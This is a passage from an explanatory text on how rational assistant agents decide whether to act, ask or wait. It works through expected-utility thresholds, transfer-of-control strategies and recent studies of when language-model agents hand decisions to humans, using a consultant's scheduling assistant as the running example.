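# Rational agents as assistants in complex tasks: how their decisions shape the results

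## What an assistant agent decides and how its decisions reach the result

An assistant agent is software that observes a task and chooses advice or actions to help a person with it. The task may be as small as moving a cursor onto an icon or as large as organising a conference. Such software is more independent than an ordinary tool. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) describes agents as working more or less independently of the people who delegated to them. One of the older definitions it collects describes programs that help with daily computer work such as reading email and maintaining a calendar.

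Suppose a consultant has an assistant agent that manages her meetings. It can read her mail and calendar, write to other people, and add, move or delete appointments. On Monday a client writes that Wednesday's meeting no longer suits him and asks to meet at another time that week. How the assistant handles this message will affect the consultant's week, the client's travel and perhaps the contract between them.

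Several companies now sell language-model assistants for work of this sort. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. The company claims they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced access for ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Google has offered Tasks in Gemini free in six countries since November, according to Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). It also offers a workplace agent that can act for one person or a whole team, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). For TechRadar's *Forget asking Gemini how to do something*, a reviewer asked Tasks to arrange a car service; it suggested times that looked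 free in the reviewer's calendar and made the reservation after approval. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* lists Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot among the competitors and cites an estimate of about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks for Meta's Muse. Most of this information comes from the makers' own descriptions and brief trials by journalists, which show what the products offer to do but not whether people are better off using them.

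### Rational choice, policies and sequences

A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, given what it believes. Utility is a number for how good a result is. Expected utility weights the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products:

EU(action) = Σ P(result | action) × U(result)

"Belief" means only the probabilities the software uses. Suppose the consultant has two free hours, Tuesday at nine and Friday at four. Tuesday is short notice, so the assistant estimates a 90% chance that the client will turn up. A Tuesday meeting would be worth 10 to the consultant because she could use its results the same week. The client is certain to come on Friday, but a meeting then would be worth only 6. A missed meeting is worth nothing. With these invented numbers, Tuesday has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Friday has 6, so a rational agent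 offers Tuesday.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no unified definition of "rational". A rational decision can mean the one closest to what a human would do, the optimal one, or a good one reached quickly. Under a common behavioural test, an agent is rational if it acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome under uncertainty. This test is practical because an observer can usually see what an agent did more easily than how it reasoned.

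Most real tasks have too many options for an agent to compare them all and choose the best. Thirty meetings, for example, can be arranged in thirty slots in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, more than any program could compare in the time a client would wait. Herbert Simon's notion of bounded rationality, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trace through the field, describes people who stop at the first option that meets some standard. Other researchers still have the agent look for the best choice, but count the computation it uses against the result. On either view, a decent slot offered within a minute may be a better choice than the ideal slot offered the next day.

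Finding the right utilities is harder than computing with them. Nobody can observe the consultant's values of 10 and 6 directly, so an assistant has to infer her preferences from her choices, much as economists have long done. Her hidden goal, meaning what she wants but has not spelled out, may include keeping Friday afternoons clear. If the agent's utilities leave this out, it will fill those afternoons even if it maximises expected utility without error.

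Scheduling also involves more than one choice. If the assistant gives away Tuesday at nine, it cannot offer the same hour to a more important client who writes an hour later. The standard model for such sequences is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- states: what the calendar and the mailbox contain at a given moment;
- actions: what the assistant can do next, such as offering an hour or sending a reminder;
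- transition probabilities: how likely each next state is after each action, for instance the chance that the client accepts;
- rewards: the value or cost of each step, such as a useful meeting held or an interruption caused.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If a client who has cancelled twice is likely to cancel again, the state has to include the number of past cancellations. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, written as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest average total reward over the whole sequence. Looking beyond the next step matters because a question such as "do you prefer mornings?" lowers the reward today but may make up for that over the following months.

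### The person, the assistant and the task

The MDP as described has a single decision maker, but the consultant makes decisions too. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) models the user as a separate agent. It divides an assistive interface into a passive part, the task, which changes predictably when someone acts on it, and an active part, the assistant, which repeatedly chooses how to change the task for the user's benefit. In the consultant's case, the task is the calendar and the mailbox, which she and the assistant both observe and act on.

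Each of the three has a state. The consultant's state includes her goals, her tiredness and what she remembers of the week, and the assistant can observe almost none of it directly. Each round of interaction follows a fixed order. The consultant observes the calendar, updates her own state and acts, perhaps by declining an invitation, which changes the calendar. The assistant then observes the new calendar, updates its estimates, including its estimate of her goal, and acts, which changes the calendar again. The rounds repeat until the job is over.

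Gori and colleagues define assistance by whose reward counts. Write π_U for the user's policy, π_A for the assistant's, and r_U,k for the reward to the user at step k. The expected total reward to the user is

J_U(π_U, π_A) = E[ Σ_k r_U,k ]

and the best assistance is the policy π_A that makes J_U as large as possible. An assistant that maximises the number of meetings booked is solving a different problem, even if the two sometimes agree. The assistant normally has no access to r_U, so a designer has to give it a substitute.

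Many systems treat the consultant as part of the environment, one more source of random variation. This is simpler than modelling her as a second agent, but it causes problems when she changes her habits. Suppose she notices that the assistant fills every blank hour, and begins to enter fictitious appointments to protect her time. The same action by the assistant now has different consequences from those of last month, so a learning algorithm that assumes stable responses is trying to learn something that keeps changing. The two-agent model can represent such behaviour, but it is hard to solve. In its general form (a partially observable stochastic game), the number of candidate policies grows double-exponentially with the length of the task, so even small cases often cannot be solved exactly in practice. Designers therefore simplify, for instance by assuming that they already know how the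 user behaves.

The model also provides a measure of delegation, which Gori and colleagues define as the case in which the user and the assistant can each make the same change in the task. The measure is the share of such changes that the assistant made. If 40 meetings were moved last month, 30 of them by the assistant, the share is 0.75. This share measures the assistant's autonomy, and it rises by the same amount whether the assistant moves a meeting well or badly.

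### The assistant's options

The assistant has five options when the client's message arrives. It can do nothing and leave the message in the inbox, where the consultant may or may not deal with it in time. It can ask her a question, such as whether Friday afternoon is really free, which takes some of her attention but tells the assistant more about her goal. It can advise her by proposing Tuesday and waiting for her reply. It can act by writing to the client and changing the calendar. Or it can transfer control to her, because the client has hinted that he wants to end the contract and she should judge when to have that conversation. The consultant then makes the choice herself, whereas the assistant still makes it after asking a question.

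The value of advice also depends on the acceptance probability, the chance that the person follows a given suggestion. If the consultant accepts Tuesday with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks Friday, the advice is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1 on the earlier numbers, minus the value lost by interrupting her. Acting at once would be worth 9 if the assistant has her goal right. How sure it must be of her goal before acting depends on the acceptance probability and how much harm a mistake would do.

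In commercial products, the user sets part of the assistant's policy in advance. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes how Custom Rules sort actions into those a dot may take independently, those that need manual approval and those it may not take.

### The path from decision to result

Things can go wrong at several points between the client's message and the final outcome for the consultant and everyone else involved, and there are several points where somebody can still correct them.

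| Stage | In the example | A possible error | Who or what can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant perceives | It reads the message and the calendar | It misreads the client's time zone | A comparison with the client's earlier messages |
| It infers the goal | It takes a blank Friday afternoon as free | The consultant keeps that time for her family | The consultant, if the assistant asks or states its assumption |
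| It chooses | It settles on Tuesday at nine | It leaves no time to travel from the meeting before | A fixed rule, such as a minimum gap between meetings |
| The person responds | She approves the proposal on her phone | She approves without reading it | A summary that shows exactly what will change |
| The world changes | The invitation goes out and the entry moves | The invitation goes to the wrong address | A check of the calendar and the sent mail afterwards |
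| Others feel the effect | The client buys a train ticket | He travels to a meeting that nobody will attend | The client, by asking for confirmation |

Mistakes usually become harder to correct further down the table. Before the invitation is sent, a correction means changing one line, but once the client has bought his ticket, it means a refund and an apology. Designers therefore often put a check just before an action that other people will notice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, users can require an agent to ask permission before it edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event. A stricter limit applies to dots when nobody has given them work. They may then read connected sources and save private notes, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, quoting OpenAI's help pages, reports that the research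 tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser.

These gates work well against wrong actions but less well against wrong inferences. If the assistant concludes from two declined invitations that the consultant dislikes mornings, it won't ask for permission, because it hasn't acted yet, but the conclusion will shape every later proposal. According to Search Engine Journal, users at launch could not view or edit a dot's individual memories, and disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had already saved from it. The consultant could therefore correct each proposal without ever finding the memory that led to it.

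The theory only partly covers the last row of the table. Gori and colleagues model one user and one assistant on a well-defined task, and J_U sums only the user's rewards. The client appears only as part of the task, so his wasted journey counts only as much as the consultant minds it. A designer who wants it to count for more has to add it explicitly to the assistant's reward.

### Good decisions that end badly

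The agent was right to offer Tuesday at nine because, on the numbers above, that offer had the best expected outcome. One time in ten, the client will still not turn up, and the consultant will have an empty hour, which is worth less to her than the Friday meeting she could have had. A careless decision can also turn out well by luck. If a storm stopped the trains on Tuesday morning, an assistant that had offered Friday by default, without considering Tuesday, would seem wise.

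A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a decision, but a run of similar cases can be strong evidence. Suppose the assistant makes ten offers of this kind, each with a stated 90% chance that the client attends. If the 90% is accurate and the cases are independent, three or more clients will fail to attend only about 7% of the time. If the true chance is 50%, this will happen about 95% of the time. In that case offering Tuesday was a mistake all along, since its expected utility was 5 against Friday's 6. An auditor can also check what information the assistant had when it chose. An assistant that acts rationally on a belief it could have corrected by opening one more email still serves the consultant poorly.

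### How errors accumulate

Suppose the consultant now asks the assistant to do a longer task, arranging a workshop with eight clients, which takes twenty steps of finding dates, sending invitations, reading replies and booking a room. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If someone catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of a result with no uncorrected errors rises to 0.998²⁰, or about 96%.

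| Steps | All succeed at 98% per step | The same, with nine errors in ten corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

Checking on this scale helps as much as cutting the assistant's error rate tenfold, which may be much harder to do. But the benefit depends heavily on the share of errors the consultant catches. If the consultant notices only half, the figure for twenty steps is about 82%.

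The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often share a cause. In the extreme case, a single misread time zone, with a 2% chance of occurring, would spoil all twenty steps, so the workshop would have no errors 98% of the time and be entirely wrong otherwise. One error can also cause others, as when a wrong date leads to a wrong room and a wrong train. This leaves the 67% unchanged if each step has a 98% chance of being right when all earlier steps were right, but it makes the failures larger. The catch rate also assumes independence, and a consultant who shares the assistant's mistaken idea about the time zone will approve the error every time. Finally, 67% is the chance of no error at all, and some errors, such as a room slightly too large, do almost no harm.

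### What different kinds of evidence can show

To know whether the assistant helps, a designer has to separate its contribution from the consultant's. Gori and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. The user may be doing most of the work, and may have learned to expect poor choices and guard against them. If the consultant quietly rings every client to confirm, her meetings will go well and the assistant will look reliable.

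Some kinds of evidence deal with this difficulty better than others. Theory can establish which policy is best under stated assumptions, but not whether the consultant satisfies them. Benchmarks and simulated users, which are programs that play the person, allow thousands of repetitions with both policies fully specified, but the results apply to real consultants only as far as the simulated one resembles them. A poorly designed test can also make a mismatch between task and machine look like a lack of ability, a risk that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss. Controlled experiments with people can compare the same task with and without the assistant, and random assignment keeps the participants' own skill from distorting the comparison, but the tasks tend to be short and the stakes low. Trials in real work measure results that matter to the people involved, but much else changes at the same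 time. The record of deployed systems includes failures that no designer thought to test for, including harm to people who never chose to use an assistant, but calculating a failure rate also requires counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

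## Theory: when an assistant should act, ask or wait

In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built LookOut, a scheduling assistant for the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for her to correct. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out how a program should choose among these three options, and researchers now apply the same reasoning to assistants that run on language models.

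The calculation needs a probability that the user has the goal in question and a utility for each possible result. LookOut took the probability from a text classifier, which its developers first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The utilities were default values that the user could change.

### The threshold for acting

A stands for acting, G for the user having the goal, and ¬ for "not". If the assistant can only act or wait, there are four possible outcomes. The utilities below are invented and use Horvitz's zero-to-one scale.

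| | She wants the help (G) | She does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts (A) | 1 | 0 |
| The assistant waits (¬A) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Waiting when she wants help is still worth 0.4, because she can open the calendar herself. Let p be the probability that she has the goal, given what the assistant has observed. The two expected utilities are

EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(wait) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

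Plotted against p, each is a straight line. The lines cross at the threshold probability p\*, where acting and waiting are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives

p\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), the loss from acting when she does not want it, and benefit = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), the gain from acting when she does. Here the harm is 0.9 and the benefit 0.6, so p\* = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. The assistant should act if it thinks the chance that she wants help is above 60%.

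The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A threshold of 90% is right for someone who minds a needless action nine times as much as she values a wanted one. The ratio changes during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises p\*, and that waiting is worse for her when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. If hurry reduces the value of waiting from 0.4 to 0.1 when she wants help, the benefit of acting rises to 0.9 and p\* falls to 0.5.

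### Asking as a third option

Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if she has the goal and 0.7 if she does not. A question is less welcome than the right action and less harmful than the wrong one. Its expected utility is

EU(ask) = 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

| Probability that she wants help | Act | Wait | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Ask |
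| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Act |

Adding the option to ask replaces the single threshold of 0.6 with two. Waiting and asking are equally good where 0.9 − 0.5p = 0.7 + 0.1p, at p ≈ 0.33, and asking and acting are equally good where 0.7 + 0.1p = p, at p ≈ 0.78. The assistant should wait below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above 0.78.

Suppose the assistant sends invitations straight to clients instead of drafting them, and a mistaken one could lose the contract. If the utility of a mistaken action is −8.1 instead of 0, the expected utility of acting is 9.1p − 8.1, which exceeds that of asking only above p ≈ 0.98. (The value −8.1 lies outside Horvitz's scale, but rescaling all the utilities to between zero and one would not change the thresholds.) The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because the utilities of waiting and asking have not changed, so the assistant now asks over nearly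 two thirds of the range of p.

Making mistakes easy to undo has the opposite effect. If she can cancel an unwanted appointment with one click, so that a mistaken action is worth 0.5, the assistant should act when the probability is above 0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this into an assistant based on a language model, which can learn what the user meant either by asking first or from her corrections after it acts. The paper reports that the assistant completed more tasks successfully and asked fewer questions than several other methods.

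Decision theorists define a question's value of information as the expected utility of the best choice after the answer minus the expected utility of the best choice now. At p = 0.6, acting and waiting both have an expected utility of 0.6. After a truthful answer, the assistant would act if she wants help and wait if she does not, which gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The value of information is therefore 0.36. The utilities of 0.8 and 0.7 used above are each 0.2 below the best result in their column, which is equivalent to getting a truthful answer and losing 0.2 to the interruption. If the interruption reduced utility by more than 0.36, asking would not be the best choice at any probability.

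Unreliable answers quickly reduce the value of asking. If she reads questions hastily and one answer in four is wrong, the gain at p = 0.6 drops from 0.36 to 0.18, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for asking. If a designer adds so many confirmation boxes that users click through them without reading, each box does more harm than good.

An assistant can also do part of the job. When LookOut could not work out a day and time from a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Each such option adds another line to the graph. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general rule for any number of options, which is to choose the one with the highest line at each probability. The paper does not assume that asking, assisting and acting always come in that order as p rises. With some utilities, asking never has the highest line, so a designer can leave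 it out.

The timing of an assistant's action matters as well as the action itself. Horvitz found, in data from several users, that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

### When the answer may not come

Withdrawing an unanswered question is harmless if the user only misses an offer of help, but it is a poor solution if a client is waiting for a reply. Horvitz's equations assign a single fixed value to asking for each state of the user's goal and have no term for how long the answer takes.

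*Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems* (Paterson and Fehling, 1992) models a Mars mission in which the main concern is delay. When a rover reaches a field of rocks, the program managing it can choose a detour itself or send a picture to experts on Earth. A signal takes 10 to 45 minutes to go there and back, not counting the time to study the picture. Utility depends only on the total time to reach the next site. Suppose the round trip takes 30 minutes and a bad route would lose three hours. Consulting Earth then saves time on average only if it cuts the chance of a bad route by more than about 17 percentage points.

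The rover has one chance to consult and then waits for the result. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, let an agent hand over a decision, take it back, and buy time in between. They write such a plan, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, as a string of letters:

- A: the agent decides at once.
- H: the agent hands the decision to the human and waits for as long as it takes.
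- HA: the agent hands it over, and takes it back and decides if no answer comes within a set time.
- HDA: the agent hands it over, buys time for the human with an action D, such as postponing the meeting, and decides itself if there is still no answer.

A number in brackets gives a time limit, so H(5)A means five minutes for the human and then the agent. The value of a strategy depends on four things. EQ(t) is the expected quality of the decision if the person or agent in control makes it at time t. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. W(t) is the cost of having left the matter open until t. The action D has a price, and in return it slows the growth of the waiting cost. The expected utility of a strategy is then

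EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

This takes the value of a decision made at each moment, weights it by the probability that the decision comes then, and adds up the results. For HA with a time limit T, the integral splits into two parts:

EU(HA) = ∫₀^T P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide. For a strategy with D, the calculation also subtracts the penalty for D and uses the slower waiting cost after D.

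A simplified case shows how the strategies compare. A client has offered a consultant two meeting times. The consultant's choice between them would be worth 10 and her assistant's 6. When the assistant asks her, the consultant answers after five minutes with probability 0.6, after thirty minutes with probability 0.2, and otherwise not until the evening. Keeping the client waiting lowers the value of either choice by a total of 1 after five minutes, 4 after thirty and 20 by the evening. Under HDA, the assistant writes to the client after five minutes to say that an answer is on its way. Sending that message lowers the value by 1, but it reduces the further loss from waiting until the thirty-minute mark from 3 to 0.5.

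| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.0 |
| H | 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (10 − 4) + 0.2 × (10 − 20) | 4.6 |
| H(5)A | 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (6 − 1) | 7.4 |
| HDA | 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (10 − 2.5) + 0.2 × (6 − 2.5) | 7.6 |

The consultant makes the better decisions, but leaving this decision with her indefinitely is the worst strategy because in one case in five she does not answer all day. A time limit removes most of that loss. The message to the client improves the result slightly further, but would not be worthwhile if it cost more than 1.5.

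Scerri and colleagues prove, however, that the agent should take a decision back only if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. Suppose waiting costs a steady 0.1 a minute and the consultant, who takes 30 minutes on average to answer, is equally likely to do so in any minute of waiting. Handing over and waiting is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, while taking the decision back after half an hour lowers the value to about 6.6. After thirty minutes of silence the assistant faces the same prospects as at the start, so if handing over was right then, continuing to wait is right now. A time limit helps when the waiting cost accelerates or when silence suggests that no answer is coming.

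Scerri and colleagues calculated the values of four strategies for Electric Elves, a system of agents that rescheduled meetings for their own research group. They assumed that users took an average of five minutes to answer at an office computer and an hour on a handheld device, and that the harm from waiting grew exponentially.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
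| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small meeting, already at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large meeting, already at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

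The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large meetings. Nearly all the improvement over A comes from asking with a time limit. Buying time adds 0.15 in one row and worsens the result in the others. Even asking gains nothing for a large meeting when the user is away. The enormous losses under H, such as 2 × 10¹⁷, reflect the exponential cost function more than the effects of waiting in a real meeting. The researchers chose that function partly because it simplified the mathematics.

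The researchers compared these values with the policies their agents had computed by solving a Markov decision process. The two agreed closely, apart from a small discrepancy in the first row and some delays before the agents asked anyone. This comparison tests whether the software implements the theory, but it is weak evidence that the theory describes meetings well, because both calculations rest on the same assumptions about costs and replies.

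To see whether longer strategies were useful elsewhere, the researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. If waiting did very little harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable decision maker and leave it there, but if waiting did a great deal of harm, it was usually better to give that decision maker a brief chance and then act.

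### Why a middling cost produces the most questions

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, which their agents did to gain time. For each penalty, they computed the best policy and counted in how many of its 2,800 states the agent would ask the user. The number was highest when the penalty was moderate, and the agent acted with more autonomy when the penalty was very low or very high.

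A small calculation shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that the consultant will be late for a meeting. Postponing it costs c. Starting on time costs 10 if she turns out to be late. Asking her costs 1 and settles the matter. The expected costs are:

- always postpone: c
- never postpone: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- ask, and postpone only if she will be late: 1 + 0.5c

If c is below 2, the assistant should postpone without asking, because a needless delay costs less than finding out whether the delay is needed. If c is above 8, it should not postpone, whatever her answer would have been. It should ask only if c is between 2 and 8, where her answer could improve the decision by enough to outweigh the cost of asking. At c = 5, for example, asking costs 3.5, while always postponing and never postponing each cost 5.

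The agents in the experiment followed the same pattern. When delays did little harm, their mistakes did too, and they could decide confidently. When delays were very harmful, the agents were confident that they should not postpone, and they more often announced that the user would not attend.

The researchers found a similar peak when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting in the meeting room, though for a partly different reason. When the penalty was low, the agent's own decisions were good enough. When it was high, the agent's decisions were poor, but it acted anyway because it could not risk a slow reply. Its greater autonomy in that case reflects time pressure rather than competence. The results are counts of states in a computed policy, and some of those states may rarely occur in use, so they do not show how many questions a user would receive in a week.

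### Thresholds for language-model agents

A language-model agent makes the same kind of decision whenever it sends a message or changes a file without checking with someone first. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold for it from two costs: c_h, the human's time if the agent hands over the decision, and c_w, the damage if the agent acts and is wrong. Handing over costs c_h for certain. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, where p is now the probability that the agent is right. The agent should therefore act only if

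p ≥ 1 − c_h / c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as the human's time, the threshold is 75%. At fifty times, it is 98%.

This formula assumes that the human always decides correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a cheap model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and it replaces this assumption with q, the probability that the helper is right. At the last step of a task, the threshold becomes q minus the ratio of the two costs. If q is 0.9 and the ratio is still one to four, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, because a less reliable helper is worth consulting less often. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

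Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on more than how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent hand over a decision when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. An assistant may be very unsure whether a new client will turn up on Tuesday, but if the consultant has never met him either, her guess is no better and asking her wastes her time. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to missing facts. It sets up planning problems that a solver can work out exactly, and values each fact by how much worse the plan could be without it. Even a very uncertain fact has no value if the best plan is the same either way.

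An agent can often search for the answer itself before asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that the best policy is to ask once a certain number of searches have failed. Another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success, multiplied by the fee and waiting time it would save, exceeds its cost. In the paper's example, the agent asks at once if the fee for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search at a fee of 3, after three at 8, and after six at 60. The number of searches grows much more slowly than the fee, presumably because each failure makes it less likely that the answer can be found by searching.

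Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do the whole calculation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, works out how each would change the best action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. The tests included guessing an animal out of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which flight a person would choose, and shopping based on requests with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, which justified asking more questions about patients.

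The researchers report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each one. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and disease task, the method averaged 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question carried a penalty of 0.05, but it fell behind at higher penalties. It scored 1.38 against 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10, and −0.96 at 0.20, where an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, the rule should not do worse on average than asking nothing, because it allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model's estimates probably overstated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues did find that its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

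### When the probability is wrong

A small error near a threshold does little harm, because the two best options are almost equally good there. In the first example, acting at a true probability of 0.75 yields 0.75, while asking would have yielded 0.775. Larger errors do more harm, and higher stakes increase that harm. Suppose the assistant believes that p is 0.99 when it is really 0.90. If a mistaken action is worth 0, acting is still the better choice, so the error does no harm. If a mistaken action is worth −8.1, acting yields 0.09, while asking would have yielded 0.79. The higher threshold of 0.98 does not prevent this mistake, because the assistant believes that p is above it.

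DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for their rule, any systematic bias in the probability raises the expected cost. An overconfident agent acts too often, and an underconfident one hands over work it could have done. They measured the bias and the thresholds of eight language models, using records of real decisions about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and film ratings. Each model first made a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on it or hand it to a human. In the main test it also received a hint giving a simple rule's accuracy in similar cases. By varying this accuracy, the researchers could find the level at which the model handed over half its decisions.

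That level was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that on the fitted line they would hand over more than half of their decisions even at perfect accuracy. Size did not explain the differences: the level was 56% for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models and 81% for the larger. The researchers had not told the models how serious a mistake would be, so none of these values was wrong in itself. But a company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its agent consults people.

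Without the hint, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and the researchers inferred those estimates from how often the models handed over. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%), but it was up to 38 percentage points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 too high for some comments.

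Stating the costs helped some models. When a mistake cost four times as much as a handover, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time at first, 76% when the prompt mentioned the costs, and 87% when it also had more room to reason. The smaller Qwen model improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both changes together. After further training on worked examples of the cost calculation, it was right almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in the training. When the researchers removed the hint, the model had still learned the calculation but lacked a good probability to use in it. It invented accuracy figures that were usually too high, and at the four-to-one ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

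The study covers only choices between two answers, where the costs are known and the human's judgement is defined as correct. Its figures will become outdated as new models replace the eight it tested, but designers can repeat the test on the new ones.

### Who sets the utilities, and whose costs count

Horvitz let users change LookOut's behaviour either by entering their own utilities or by setting the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it also fixes the ratio of harm to benefit, and the user may not realise what ratio she has chosen. Nor does the threshold adjust when the stakes change. If a user picks 78% with draft appointments in mind, the assistant will act much too readily once it can send invitations.

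Some costs can be calculated in money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of human review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay. The harm when an abusive comment stays online or a client feels neglected has no comparable price. A designer has to judge how serious such harm is, and the thresholds depend on that judgement.

Scerri and colleagues doubted that ordinary users could express their knowledge as rewards and probabilities, so they added a tool that let users forbid or require particular actions in particular situations. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required the agent to consult them if they were in the office when a meeting was due. Such rules protect against errors in both the probabilities and the utilities, because no estimate can override them. But when the researchers combined ten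 rules from all their users, more than any single user was willing or able to supply, these excluded only 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model. The agent still needed utilities to choose its actions in the rest.

The equations also don't specify whose utilities to count. Horvitz counts only the user's, while Scerri and colleagues include the time of everyone waiting in the meeting room. This choice can change what the assistant should do. In the first example, suppose a mistaken appointment also sends the client on a wasted journey, a loss of 1 on the same scale. Counting that loss raises the threshold for acting from 0.78 to 0.89. An assistant that is 85% sure should therefore act if it counts only the consultant's utilities, but ask if it also counts the client's.

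The demand on the user's attention is also easy to underestimate, because the theory usually evaluates questions one at a time. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Scerri and colleagues note that a person given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Suppose each question gains 0.36, as in the example above, and the penalty is 0.2 for the first question of the day and rises by 0.02 with each further one. The ninth question's penalty then equals its gain, so the assistant should stop at eight. If the consultant has two assistants and each counts only its own questions, they may ask her sixteen, and the last will carry a penalty of 0.50.

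## Theory: helping a person whose goals and habits are unknown

The thresholds for acting, asking and waiting depend on p, the probability that the user has a particular goal. LookOut estimated p from the text of a single message. An assistant that watches someone work has more evidence, because people with different goals tend to do different things. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues worked out how an assistant can infer a goal from a person's actions and choose its help accordingly.

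### Inferring a goal from actions

Their model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, adds the following parts to an ordinary MDP:

- a finite set of goals, from which the person picks one at the start and keeps it to the end;
- separate actions for the person and the assistant, usually including doing nothing;
- the person's policy, π(action | state, goal), which depends on her goal as well as on the state;
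- starting probabilities for the states and the goals.

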